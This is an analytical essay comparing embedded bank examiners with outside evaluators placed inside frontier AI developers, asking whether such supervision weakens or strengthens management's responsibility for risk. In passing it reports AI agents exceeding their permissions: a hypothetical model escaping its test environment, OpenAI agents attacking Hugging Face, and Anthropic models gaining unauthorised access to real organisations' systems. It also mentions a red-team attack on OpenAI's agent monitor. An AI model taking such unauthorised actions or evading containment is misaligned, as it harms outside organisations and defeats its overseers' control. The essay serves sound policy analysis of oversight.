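# Supervisors inside firms' risk controls: does management stay responsible?

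## Supervisors inside firms and what managers answer for

In some industries one firm's failure can hurt many outsiders, and governments watch the largest firms closely. A banking agency may assign a team of officials to one bank, where they read internal papers, attend meetings and question staff all year round. A supervisor is an official with access to a firm's private information and discretion over how to act on it. An embedded supervisor works on one firm and has continuing access to its people, systems and meetings, with or without a desk in its building. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began in 2026 to admit private organisations on somewhat similar terms. These third-party evaluators test a developer's models or safety practices from outside its chain of command.

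"Management responsibility" here means the duty of a firm's board and executives to control its risks and to bear the consequences when they do not. A supervisor working inside the firm's risk controls might weaken that responsibility by leading managers to treat risk as partly someone else's job, or strengthen it because managers know they are being watched. The effect might also depend on what the supervisor is allowed to do.

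Suppose an evaluator stationed at an AI company reads the plan for a large training run and notices that the monitoring will cover only part of the run. She thinks this is dangerous but says nothing. Three weeks later, the model gets out of its test environment and damages another company's systems. Who is responsible for the damage?

The silence is invented, but outside evaluators have been given desks at an AI developer. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the developer Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had office space, company hardware and access to internal tools.

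### Three meanings of "answer for"

People use "responsible" for at least three things, which often belong to different people.

One way to be responsible for something is to have the task of doing it. The company's managers chose the training run, the staff and the safeguards, so making the run safe was their job. The evaluator's agreement defined her task. If it covered only finished models, the plan for the run was not part of that task.

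Another form of responsibility is having to explain one's own decisions. The chief executive may have to tell the board, a regulator or a legislature why the run went ahead. The evaluator may have to tell her employer why she kept quiet. This differs from explaining an event. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident. He could describe what METR's investigation had found, but only OpenAI could account for its own decisions.

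The last is bearing the penalty, which may be a fine, a dismissal, a lawsuit or a lost investment. Even without a supervisor, the penalty can fall on someone other than the person who had the task. When a bank pays a fine, the money comes from its shareholders, while the executives who had the task may keep their jobs and bonuses. A supervisor adds one more party who can have a task, owe an explanation or take some of the blame.

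In the example, it was the managers' job to control the run, and both they and the evaluator probably owe somebody an explanation. The penalty depends on the law, the contract, and whether the board accepts "the evaluator saw it too" as an excuse.

It also matters who heard nothing from her. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A clause like that would explain why she told the public nothing, but not why she told the managers nothing, and it is the managers who might have taken her silence for clearance.

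Outsiders can make the same mistake. After its early pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic, METR wrote *Clarifying METR's auditing role* to dispel the mistaken idea that it officially oversaw the AI companies and would raise the alarm if something looked wrong. It called the pilots informal and said it did not yet have formal arrangements with the companies.

### Dilution and capture

Dilution is a fall in managers' own effort to control risk, or in the consequences they face, caused by a supervisor's involvement. Either can fall without the other. A company that cancels its own review of a training run because an evaluator will read the plan has reduced its effort. A board that keeps an executive it would otherwise have dismissed, because the evaluator raised no objection, has reduced the consequences, even if the executive worked as hard as ever. Weaker consequences will probably weaken effort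 over time, but that prediction needs evidence.

Dilution does not necessarily leave the public worse off. Suppose a developer has ten people checking training runs and moves three of them to other work when six outside evaluators arrive. The company's own effort has fallen, but thirteen people now do the checking. If it had moved eight, only eight checkers would remain, two fewer than at the start. This count treats all checkers as equally good, though an outsider who is still learning the company's systems should count for less, and one who finds what insiders overlook should count for more. An objection to embedding based on dilution therefore has to show both that managers do less and that the supervisor fails to make up the difference.

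The word "caused" also matters, because a company that neglected its checks before any evaluator came has a management problem that the evaluator did not create.

Capture is a different failure, in which a supervisor drifts towards serving the interests of the firm it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, where he argued that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that governs them. Writers now use "capture" more widely, for any leniency that favours the firm over the public. It can come from money, most obviously when an examiner hopes for a better-paid job at the bank, or from daily contact that leads the examiner to see the world as the bankers do. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that sceptics of the plan to embed evaluators in AI companies also raise the charge of capture.

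Capture changes how the supervisor behaves, while dilution changes how managers behave. If the evaluator kept quiet because she liked the team or wanted to join it, that was capture. If the managers skipped their own review because they trusted her to speak up, that was dilution, which could happen even if she had perfect integrity. It might even be more likely then, since managers would have more reason to rely on her. The remedies therefore differ. Agencies counter capture by rotating examiners between banks and making them wait before they take a job at a bank they oversaw, but neither measure gives managers a reason to do more.

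### The firm's own three lines

A firm already has internal controls before outside supervisors arrive. These are the procedures it uses to find, limit and report its own risks. Large firms usually divide this work among three groups, which risk managers call the three lines.

- The business unit takes the risk and has the everyday job of keeping it within limits. A lending desk that checks a borrower's income before it pays out is running a control of this kind.
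- The risk function sets the limits, adds up exposures across the firm and challenges the business unit when it goes too far.
- Internal audit reports to the board and checks whether the controls work, the risk function's included.

At an AI developer, the business unit would be the team preparing the training run. The risk function would be the safety staff who set conditions for the run, and internal audit would check whether the team met them. A young company may not have an audit unit, and some banks don't either. The Federal Reserve's *Risk-focused Safety and Soundness Examinations and Inspections* (1996), a letter from the US central bank to the heads of its supervision staff, allows for this. In many banks, an independent auditor tests the controls and reports directly to the board or its audit committee, but a small bank may give the job to other staff independent of the area under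 review.

Everyone in the three lines works for the firm, and management decides how many people they have and whether to heed them. A supervisor is formally outside all three lines, but the boundary is less clear in daily work. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend), except for set categories such as customer data and legally privileged material. An engineer who sends METR's team a plan could easily feel that someone in the risk function has looked at it.

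### How bank supervision works

Most experience with embedded supervisors comes from banks. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes supervision as officials' power to obtain private information outside any formal investigation, combined with the power to decide how to respond, from an informal word to a serious penalty.

Supervisors monitor the largest banks continuously. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. Examiners do a full examination of most banks on or around a single date, but at many large banks they spread it over a year in a series of reviews, each covering one or two parts of the business. Between reviews they read the bank's regular reports and meet its managers, and they may ask the managers how they became comfortable with a particular decision.

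Examiners look first at how the bank manages risk, then at the risks themselves. Under the Federal Reserve's letter, if the bank's risk management appears sound, they run a few tests to verify that and base their conclusions largely on management's own assessment. If the tests raise doubts, they test much more. If they believe managers have been less than candid, they should do substantial testing on site and take follow-up action, which can include enforcement.

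The method saves effort because the examiner relies on the bank's controls, and it leaves the bank to manage its own risk. If the bank's managers also began to rely on the examiner, responsibility would be diluted, because each side would be counting on work the other had stopped doing.

When examiners find a weakness that the bank must correct, they can issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), a formal finding that carries no fine. Managers must fix the weakness, and examiners check the fix. A bank that doesn't correct the problem risks enforcement action.

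### Five levels of involvement

A supervisor may do five things, here in rising order of involvement.

1. Observe. Bank examiners read board papers, budgets and internal management reports, and they talk to managers about their plans. At AI companies, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, embedded evaluators could watch training and speak with staff.
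2. Test. Examiners review a sample of a bank's commercial loans and enlarge the sample if the loans cast doubt on the bank's own ratings. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026. In a separate exercise, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system with which OpenAI monitors its own agents, and they found new vulnerabilities.
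3. Advise. Examiners recommend corrections. METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines that METR's updated review anticipated.
4. Approve. A bank that wants to buy another bank must apply to its regulator and wait for consent. The AI example is a proposal. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government agency that could block or pull models posing unacceptable risk, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports.
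5. Operate a control. Ordinary bank examiners stop short of this. The nearest case is conservatorship, in which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation takes over a failed bank and runs it, controls and all, as it did with the California lender IndyMac in 2008. In AI the nearest case is Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes its assignment at OpenAI as monitoring and debugging training runs, mainly for the use of OpenAI's own researchers, and thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Those researchers still decide what to do with the findings, so Goodfire operates part of a control at most.

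MRAs fall somewhere between advice and approval. They are more than advice because the bank cannot decline them, but the bank needs no permission to carry on with its business in the meantime.

The silent evaluator's position changes along this scale. If she may only observe, the run goes ahead whatever she thinks, and her fault is failing to warn. If the run needs her approval, her silence stops it, unless the rules treat a missed deadline as consent. If she operates the monitoring herself, the gap in it is her failure, and the managers have to explain why they gave her the job.

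### Being there and having a say

Supervisors can work inside a company without having power over its decisions. The evaluators whom Amodei proposed in September 2026 would have permanent, employee-like access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. This role covers observing and testing, and perhaps some advising, but the article mentions no power to stop a training run. An outside agency could have that power without placing anyone in the company.

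The same separation exists in banking. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, tends to station examiners permanently at the largest ones, while British supervisors mostly work from their own offices. Even the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants work on site because there is physical equipment to look at.

Access is also distinct from authority over a release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) complain that outside evaluators of AI models often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, and they propose a common scheme for describing what evaluators receive. An evaluator could have ample access, information and time and still have no say over a release. An agency could also have the power to approve a release but very little to base its decision on, which is probably worse.

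### Who sends the outsider

Three kinds of supervisor may work inside a firm. A government official enters under legal authority and can stay without the firm's consent. A mandated evaluator works for a private body, but the law requires the firm to have one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a similar rule, under which every frontier developer would have to bring in an independent evaluator to check the developer's own tests and risk reports and publish its conclusions. The proposal would not require the evaluator to work inside the firm. An invited evaluator is there by agreement with the firm, on terms the two negotiated.

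Companies invite evaluators in on widely varying terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that carries out narrower reviews for Anthropic, needs the company's approval before it publishes, according to Infobae. METR does not, though Anthropic can require redactions in a few predefined categories. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide notes. Payment and other business ties mostly affect the risk of capture. For dilution, the terms of reference probably matter more, because managers can only rely on an evaluator for work they believe she is doing. An invited evaluator agrees her scope with the company, and the engineers who work near her may never have read that agreement.

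## The case that embedding weakens management's responsibility

An influential version of this view comes from Britain, although it concerned inspectors who visited workplaces rather than being stationed in them. In 1970 the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens to review the country's protections for people at work. About 1,000 people a year were dying on the job, and about half a million were being injured. The committee reported in 1972, and people still use its report to support their arguments. Payne (2018), in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, submitted the whole report to a committee of Queensland's parliament to support criminal penalties for the worst cases of employers withholding wages.

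The Robens committee's first complaint was that Britain had too much safety law. Nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations applied to workplaces, and in England seven inspectorates enforced them alongside local authorities. The committee thought that so many rules led people to see safety as something outside agencies impose. It saw this attitude in some witnesses at its hearings, who wanted inspectors to visit much more often, although the country had hundreds of thousands of workplaces. It wrote that the system encouraged "rather too much reliance on state regulation, and rather too little on personal responsibility", and that the primary responsibility lay with "those who create the risks and those who work with them".

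To explain how rules could make a manager less careful, the committee started from how rarely any one person sees a serious accident. A foreman may work for years without one, so his own experience does not keep him alert. Other things must, such as directors who ask about safety, good training, or sometimes the law. If he believes that the regulations and the inspector have already dealt with a danger, he has one less reason to look for it himself. The committee called apathy the most important single cause of accidents and expected it to last as long as people thought that more regulations and more inspectors could keep them safe.

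This is a claim of dilution, because it blames outside regulation for reducing the effort of the people who manage the risk. The committee based it mostly on what its members had heard and seen over two years of submissions and visits. If anything, the long-run figures point the other way. In British factories, the yearly death rate fell from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the 1960s, under the kind of system the committee was criticising. The committee accepted that this approach had served the country well, but feared that progress had stalled during the 1960s. It also pointed to new chemicals and larger stores of explosive materials, either of which could stall progress without any change in managers' attitudes.

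The committee also noticed managers who thought only about production. A manager who skips a check to meet a target is not leaving safety to an inspector, and removing the inspector would not make him do the check. History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* notes that critics have called the Robens philosophy naive and misconceived, though both critics and admirers agree that it changed British practice. The philosophy led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974.

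One passage comes closer to embedding because it concerns a named person on site whose job is safety. Some people wanted a law requiring every firm above a certain size to appoint a safety officer. Shipbuilding and construction already had limited requirements of this kind, and the committee did not find the experience encouraging. It was hard to ensure that firms appointed suitable people, and an obligatory appointment could lead others to "act as though their own responsibilities for safety and health are thereby decreased". However, the officer was an employee, and the committee gave no figures for how often colleagues took less responsibility.

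The argument about reliance carries over to embedding, because an embedded supervisor is easier to rely on than a factory inspector. A manager who left safety to the inspector in 1972 was relying on someone he seldom saw, whereas an AI company's engineers may see the evaluators every day. But much of what Robens disliked was the number of rules, written in language that managers could not follow. That objection does not carry over, because a supervisor who can talk to managers and use her discretion might need fewer rules.

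### Four routes to dilution

A supervisor could also weaken management in ways other than reliance. Managers might work to resolve her findings instead of reducing risk, share the blame with her after a failure, or escape punishment because she had accepted what they did.

Management can end up leaving the checking to the supervisor without anyone deciding to. For example, an AI developer's safety staff and an outside evaluator might both review the plan for each training run. For a year, the staff find nothing that the evaluator has missed. When a deadline gets tight, the internal review is the obvious thing to shorten, and after the third deadline it has become a formality. Each step is reasonable if the evaluator is checking the same things and would object to a problem. But if her agreement covers only part of the plan, nobody is now checking the rest. Officials who reformed American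 meat inspection in the 1990s had a similar worry about plants that left problems for the government's inspectors to find.

**Working to satisfy findings.** Managers tend to put off risks that no supervisor has written down, because those risks, unlike findings, have no owner, no deadline and nobody who will ask about them. This does no harm when the findings cover the largest risks, because closing them makes the firm safer. It becomes a problem when the risks that supervisors can easily write down are not the ones that hurt people.

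The Robens committee had a good example of that gap. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and counted 270 reportable accidents. They could attribute only 50 of these to clear breaches of the regulations, so a site manager who removed every breach might have prevented about a fifth of the accidents. More regulations would not have helped much either, because most of the accidents came from habits of work, untidy sites and human error. The survey shows that a site can comply with the regulations and still be unsafe. But this argument also depends on managers having neglected the causes of the other 220 accidents because they were busy complying, which the survey doesn't show.

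**Sharing the blame.** After a failure, managers can truthfully say that the supervisor saw the plan and raised no objection. Even if this is no legal defence, it helps them if it makes the board hesitate to dismiss anyone, or if it diverts half the questions at a public hearing to the supervisor's agency. Managers then face weaker consequences for failure, but they put in less effort only if they count in advance on having this excuse.

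The Robens report describes how quickly outside bodies can become involved in a danger. Someone asked a local fire brigade for advice on demolishing empty oil tanks at a site called Dudgeons Wharf. Fire officers visited and decided that the site was or might be a factory, and so a matter for the Factory Inspectorate. The factory inspector was unsure which of two sets of rules applied and asked his superior. The question was still unanswered two weeks later, when there was an explosion. The committee was careful not to suggest that the legal uncertainty had affected what happened. Still, the fire brigade and the Inspectorate both then had something to explain, which must have drawn some attention away from whoever was running the demolition.

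However, management and the supervisor can both be fully blamed for the same failure. A board can dismiss an executive while an agency disciplines its own examiner. The argument holds only where the people who impose penalties treat the supervisor's silence as an excuse for management.

**Reluctance to punish.** Suppose the silent evaluator from the earlier example works for a government agency with the power to fine. She knew about the gap in the monitoring and let it pass. If the agency considers a fine, it has to explain why conduct that its own officer accepted in March deserves a penalty in April, so it may settle for a warning. The official may be protecting her own record rather than acting out of loyalty to the company, so this need not be capture. An evaluator from a private body cannot fine anyone, but she can write a mild report for the same reason.

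Leniency alone would not prove that embedding makes punishment less likely, because it can have other causes. The Robens committee found that factory inspectors were reluctant to prosecute because each case took a lot of work and the fines were too small to trouble a large firm. The committee wanted prosecutions only for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences that had caused or could have caused serious injury, and Payne wanted Queensland's legislators to notice that part of its report. Showing that embedding has an effect would require comparing similar offences at similar firms, some where a supervisor had accepted the practice beforehand and some where none had.

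### What the Federal Reserve changed

American bank regulators have changed their methods in ways that would please people who think embedded supervision dilutes management's responsibility. But they have mostly justified the changes by saying that supervision costs too much or directs attention to the wrong things. A bank can have both problems even if its managers work as hard as ever on risk.

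The Federal Reserve proposed guidance on the effectiveness of bank boards in 2017 and issued it in 2021, out of concern that supervisory demands had blurred the roles of boards and managers. This could weaken responsibility, since a manager may treat a plan that the board has reviewed line by line as the board's plan, and a board that spends its meetings on such plans has less time to question the manager. But the confusion is between two groups inside the bank. It is related to dilution, and would become dilution only if it led one group to do less.

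The next change concerned who confirms that a bank has fixed a problem. After a matter requiring attention (MRA), the bank's internal audit may check the correction, and examiners have traditionally checked it again. Aiken and Williams (2025), in *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, told the Federal Reserve's examiners to stop this second check unless they had rated the bank's internal audit unsatisfactory. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, replaced that memo in April 2026 and widened the exceptions. Examiners now do their own check in three situations:

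- the bank has no internal audit function;
- supervisory staff have determined that the audit function is ineffective or unsatisfactory;
- internal audit has not validated the fix.

Otherwise they assess the audit's work and, if it is satisfactory, rely on it.

The two memos also differ on what examiners should do after a bank fixes a problem. Aiken and Williams wanted them to close the finding, then monitor whether the fix lasted. Guynn and Williams dropped the instruction to monitor and told examiners not to test whether a fix holds up over time. If it fails, they wanted examiners to issue a new finding or take stronger action.

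Someone worried about diluting management's responsibility could sensibly defend the new arrangement with an argument the memos don't make. If examiners always repeat the audit, they may catch a careless auditor's mistakes, so the bank has less reason to pay for a good auditor. Relying on the audit instead leaves the bank responsible for any mistakes. Guynn and Williams call the second check duplicative, and they want examiners to stop spending excessive attention on processes and paperwork that pose no material risk. They do not claim that bankers had begun to leave risk control to examiners.

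The arrangement is also risky because the auditors work for the bank and, with no monitoring planned, a weak fix may go unnoticed until the original problem comes back.

Another provision in the April memo deals more directly with managers' effort. If a bank finds a serious deficiency itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, examiners will normally treat it as a nonbinding "supervisory observation" rather than an MRA. This gives managers a reason to look for problems instead of leaving the checking to examiners. The drawback is that a deficiency serious enough for a binding demand may now get only a comment.

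### The 2026 rule on examiners' findings

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) went further in August 2026. Together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), it put limits on findings into a regulation. Under OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners may issue an MRA on either of two grounds. One is an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law or regulation. The other is a practice that passes both parts of a test:

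1. The practice is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation.
2. It has already materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or, if it continues, could reasonably be expected to do so under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. A material risk of loss to the fund that insures bank deposits also counts.

"Harm to financial condition" means losses or other damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* (2026), a law-firm commentary, points out that these are all the things on which examiners rate a bank except management. Poor management can still lead to an MRA, but only through a breach of the law or an actual or expected effect on the bank's finances.

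A smaller harm counts as material at a large or complex bank, where more can go wrong. Examiners may look at a single business line there, but they look at a small local bank as a whole.

The agencies say they want everyone to focus on material financial risks, and otherwise to leave boards and managers free to make daily decisions according to their business judgment and appetite for risk. An examiner may still mention a weak procedure as a supervisory observation, but the bank doesn't have to fix it or tell its board, and the examiner may not demand a plan or track what the bank does. Nor can she turn the observation into an MRA just because the bank has repeatedly ignored it. One commenter on the draft wanted examiners to have that power, but the agencies refused, saying that "institutions, and not the agencies, exercise their own judgment" on such improvements. OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound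 Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a bulletin to bank chief executives, describes the arrangement as a way for examiners to share their expertise while the bank keeps the decision.

This is the closest the rule comes to the view that supervision weakens management. The agencies say who ought to decide, but they do not say that managers had stopped deciding or had grown careless because examiners were deciding for them. Most of their case concerns the burden on banks. The OCC expects the rule to save banks more than $100 million a year, partly because some hire consultants to deal with findings, at up to $1,200 an hour for top firms. The agencies had also often kept an MRA open long after the bank had fixed the problem, to see whether the fix lasted, and they worried that the growing number of open MRAs could draw the attention of boards and managers to finished work.

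Some supporters went a little further. One commenter said bank employees were spending more and more of their time on examiners' demands. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies*, another law-firm commentary, described past examinations as something of a "check-the-box" exercise and welcomed a bar on examiners imposing their own managerial judgment. This is roughly the argument that managers work to satisfy examiners' findings. But it comes from people with an interest in lighter supervision, and time spent on a finding isn't wasted if the problem was worth fixing.

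### The objection about early signs

Opponents of the rule answered that procedures matter before any money is lost. A bank with careless rules for approving loans may look healthy for years, because bad loans take time to default. Weak procedures would then be an early sign of financial trouble, and an examiner who must connect them to material harm may have to wait until the harm is close. Some commenters added that banks might improve their financial results by weakening their controls.

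The agencies replied that the commenters had not shown the link between procedures and later losses, and that such a link did not match the agencies' own supervisory experience. They added that examiners can still mention weak procedures informally, and can issue an MRA when a weakness meets the test. In response to the concern that banks would neglect their controls, the agencies said they expected banks to operate prudently, and that the agencies themselves expected to deal with any material risks.

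I don't think this settles the matter. The objection in the first reply also applies to the agencies, because they asked their critics for evidence but offered experience in return.

 

The OCC also concedes that the narrower test could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure, though it thinks this unlikely. Both agencies argue that the test still lets supervisors act early, and that it would have allowed an MRA over the risks that caused Silicon Valley Bank to fail in 2023.

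Two details of the rule affect the consequences managers face. A bank must act on an MRA, but failing to do so no longer counts by itself as an "unsafe or unsound practice", one of the legal grounds on which the agencies can issue orders and fines. The final rule keeps the old standards for cases against individuals, although the agencies' draft would have applied the new definition of an unsafe practice to a bank's directors, officers and staff as well. Under the draft, an employee of a very large bank could have made reckless loans without any penalty and then moved to a smaller bank to do the same, because one person's misconduct can rarely do material harm to a bank that size.

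The rule takes effect on 2 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026), and results will take time to appear. The FDIC examines the small banks it supervises every 12 or 18 months, so some of them will not have an examination under the new test until 2028. Even then, the number of MRAs will be a poor guide, because the OCC expects the narrower test to reduce it whatever managers do. The weak procedures that examiners may now only mention will be a more useful guide. If supervision had been weakening management, more banks should start to fix these without an order. If banks leave them alone and losses follow, the opponents were right that weak procedures are an early sign of trouble.

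## The case that embedding strengthens management's responsibility

Supporters of close supervision worry more about what managers neglect when no outsider is watching. A board can question an executive only about a danger that somebody has noticed, and an agency can penalise only the failures it finds out about. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in May 2026 OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from agents under test, but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. Anthropic's managers already had a duty to prevent those break-ins, but nobody could hold them to it until the search uncovered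 the cases.

A supervisor with inside information makes that duty easier to enforce, because she can look without waiting for the company to do so. She may still miss things. OpenAI's own engineers had the evidence for weeks. But she isn't trying to finish a training run, so she may be more willing to ask what the traffic was. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, drew a similar lesson from that summer's incidents, saying that voluntary reports from AI companies had proven insufficient. He called for powers to investigate serious incidents and a clearer view of how companies use their models internally.

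### An ally for the risk officer

Outside scrutiny could also change who wins arguments inside the firm. Suppose the head of safety at an AI company wants to postpone a training run for two weeks, until the monitoring covers all of it. The head of research objects that a competitor is about to release a model. The delay would certainly set the company back, while an accident may never happen, so the chief executive sides with research. Then a supervisor asks why the monitoring covers only part of the run. The chief executive has to give a reason to someone who doesn't work for her, and the person best placed to judge that reason is the head of safety she overruled. If the supervisor can order more tests, a poor answer could delay the company by more than two weeks.

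The head of safety gains only if the supervisor shares his concern. If she reads the plan and is satisfied, he is worse off, because the chief executive can say that an independent expert sees no problem.

He also needs to be able to object safely. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record every consequential decision before they act on it, including who challenged it and what they said. The supervisor would read the whole record but keep the challengers' names out of the public summary, so that a junior employee could object without being punished. Colleagues in the meeting would still know who had objected, so the proposal also needs a rule against retaliation, like the one that protects any worker who pulls the cord to stop a Toyota production line. It also requires challengers whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going ahead, which may be hard to arrange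 at a company where most employees own shares.

### After a written finding

Once a supervisor has told managers in writing that the monitoring has a gap, the managers can no longer say they did not know. They must close the gap or have a reason for leaving it open. If the model later escapes through it, the board and the courts have a dated record of the warning. The silent evaluator failed the public most clearly by not giving such a warning, because a two-line message would have prevented the managers from claiming ignorance.

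Rosenbacke and colleagues want a company's own records to have the same effect. If an executive overrides a warning, the record includes her name. A company that adopts the practice can't later say that nobody knew. Reviewers would judge the decision rather than its outcome, so an executive could defend a choice that turned out badly if she had stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing, but not if she had ignored the warning without giving a reason.

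That seems fair, though it rewards executives for writing good answers as well as making good decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues also concede that a record gives outsiders only an explanation. They write that "the name is decoration" unless the explanation can lead to a correction or a penalty.

### Barr's defence of bank supervision

In November 2025, Federal Reserve governor Barr argued that bank examiners were losing the means to impose consequences for what they find. *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (Barr, 2025) starts from the claim that market discipline alone does not stop banks from taking too much risk. Rules set minimum standards, such as how much capital a bank must hold. Examiners make sure banks follow the rules as conditions change, and they look for weaknesses that could bring down one bank or spread to others. They also assess whether a bank understands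 its own risks and whether its controls work, which on Barr's account leaves the bank responsible for managing those risks.

Supervisory ratings give managers a reason to run risk controls well. Examiners rate each bank's management as well as its finances, and a poor rating can keep a bank from expanding or buying another firm. Directors who want to make an acquisition therefore have to care about weaknesses that have not yet caused losses. Barr thinks poor management usually shows up first in muddled processes and unclear accountability, long before it reduces a bank's capital.

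Barr expected several changes to weaken these incentives. The Federal Reserve had just revised its ratings for the largest banks, which he said would let firms with significant governance problems expand and give them less reason to fix those problems. The revision also dropped the presumption that a large firm with significant deficiencies would face enforcement action. He said that under the rule on findings, which the OCC and FDIC had then only proposed, a bank could have "woefully deficient" controls against money laundering and still escape an MRA. The Federal Reserve also planned to cut its Washington supervision staff by 30 per cent by the end of 2026. Barr expected fewer findings and slower responses, and noted that rebuilding supervisory capacity after the 2008 crisis had taken nearly a decade.

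Barr's remarks on stress tests come closest to the claim about risk officers. In a stress test, supervisors estimate how a bank's capital and earnings would hold up in a severe recession or a market collapse. Barr said the Federal Reserve's proposed changes would make the tests easier to game and "erode incentives for strong independent risk management". He did not explain why, but presumably a bank that faces a demanding test needs people who can find its weak points beforehand, and those people lose influence when the bank can count on passing. But supervisors can run a stress test without being embedded in the bank, so his remarks support outside scrutiny in general more than they support embedding.

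Barr was defending his own institution's work and mostly offered predictions, but he did cite some evidence. In a working paper that the OCC published in 2021, Gaul and Jones found that examiners' rating of a bank's management helps to predict its later performance and risk. This is awkward for the OCC, which told critics of its 2026 rule that a link between weak procedures and later losses did not match its experience. The finding does not prove the critics right, though, because a management rating covers far more than one weak procedure.

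Barr also cited research finding that banks under more oversight are safer and just as profitable. Even if that is correct, it does not show whether managers or examiners made the banks safer. Managers may have tried harder because examiners were watching, or they may have tried less while examiners caught enough mistakes to make up for it. Barr did not consider the second possibility.

### Wills's proposal for AI developers

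Wills wants to give officials similar powers over frontier AI developers. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. The developer would then report regularly on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information about anything that worried them, observe internal meetings and read documents about what a model can and cannot do. They would also learn about models the developer uses internally but has not announced.

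At first the supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a developer's licence. Wills prefers this discretion to detailed rules because the technology changes quickly and many of the worst risks are still speculative. Discretion also lets officials reward good behaviour. A company that shares information and responds to concerns can expect lighter oversight, which gives managers a reason to report their own problems early.

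The 2025 article *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* recommends supervision only for industries that meet three conditions: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. It argues that frontier AI meets all three.

In his summary of the argument, Wills concedes a good deal:

- Supervisors may become too deferential to the industry, especially when companies can pay them far more than the government does.
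- They may use their discretion in arbitrary or biased ways, or so vigorously that they hold back useful inventions.
- Companies may not know in advance what will count as compliance.
- Supervisors' access to company secrets makes them a target for hackers.
- The agency's remit may grow until it loses sight of the most serious risks.

He believes that none of these drawbacks defeats the proposal. He does not list the possibility that managers will leave risk control to the supervisor. When he writes of "diluting", he means the agency's focus as its remit grows, not management's responsibility.

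Wills describes how supervision changes the decision to release a risky model. An unsupervised company relies on its own judgment and whatever safety commitments it has published, while supervision lets officials bring in the public interest. He presents this as a benefit, and it may well be one for the public. But when a release goes wrong, the company can then point to an agency that could have delayed it and did not.

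### Continuous supervision by a dedicated team

Arguments about information and discretion leave open how often a supervisor should check a company and how many companies she should watch at once. Some who accept Wills's case want one team to watch one developer all year. AI companies concentrate their safety tests around the release of a new model, but the danger may come earlier, when they use the model in their own research. Kwon and Casper (2026) examined how American and European rules dealt with such internal use in 2025 and found that a one-time compliance check can miss ongoing changes to internal systems, and that regulators may not know enough to notice.

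Continuous supervision is also harder to game. A company that knows which figures it must report can work on those figures, but it cannot prepare as easily for unexpected questions. Employees can still keep secrets by talking in person, and supervisors depend on the company to select and summarise much of what they read. Supporters answer that a company caught hiding something can expect a deeper and more expensive investigation, and that evasion would be an even bigger problem for a regulator who visited once a year.

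Such close attention is expensive, but affordable at the largest banks because there are few of them. The same may be true of frontier AI, where only three to six American companies work. Fees from the supervised companies could pay for it, as they often do in finance.

A further claim is that supervisors should begin with the developer's own risk process, as the Federal Reserve's examiners do at banks, which leaves the company responsible for managing its risks. If something looked doubtful, supervisors might try to reproduce a surprising result from a safety test. *The Frontier Act*, a US bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan, would give licensed outside reviewers the similar job of assessing whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance and monitoring were adequate. A 2026 proposal from the advocacy group ARI would combine government examination with accredited private verifiers,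 and have developers report every quarter on how far they have automated their AI research.

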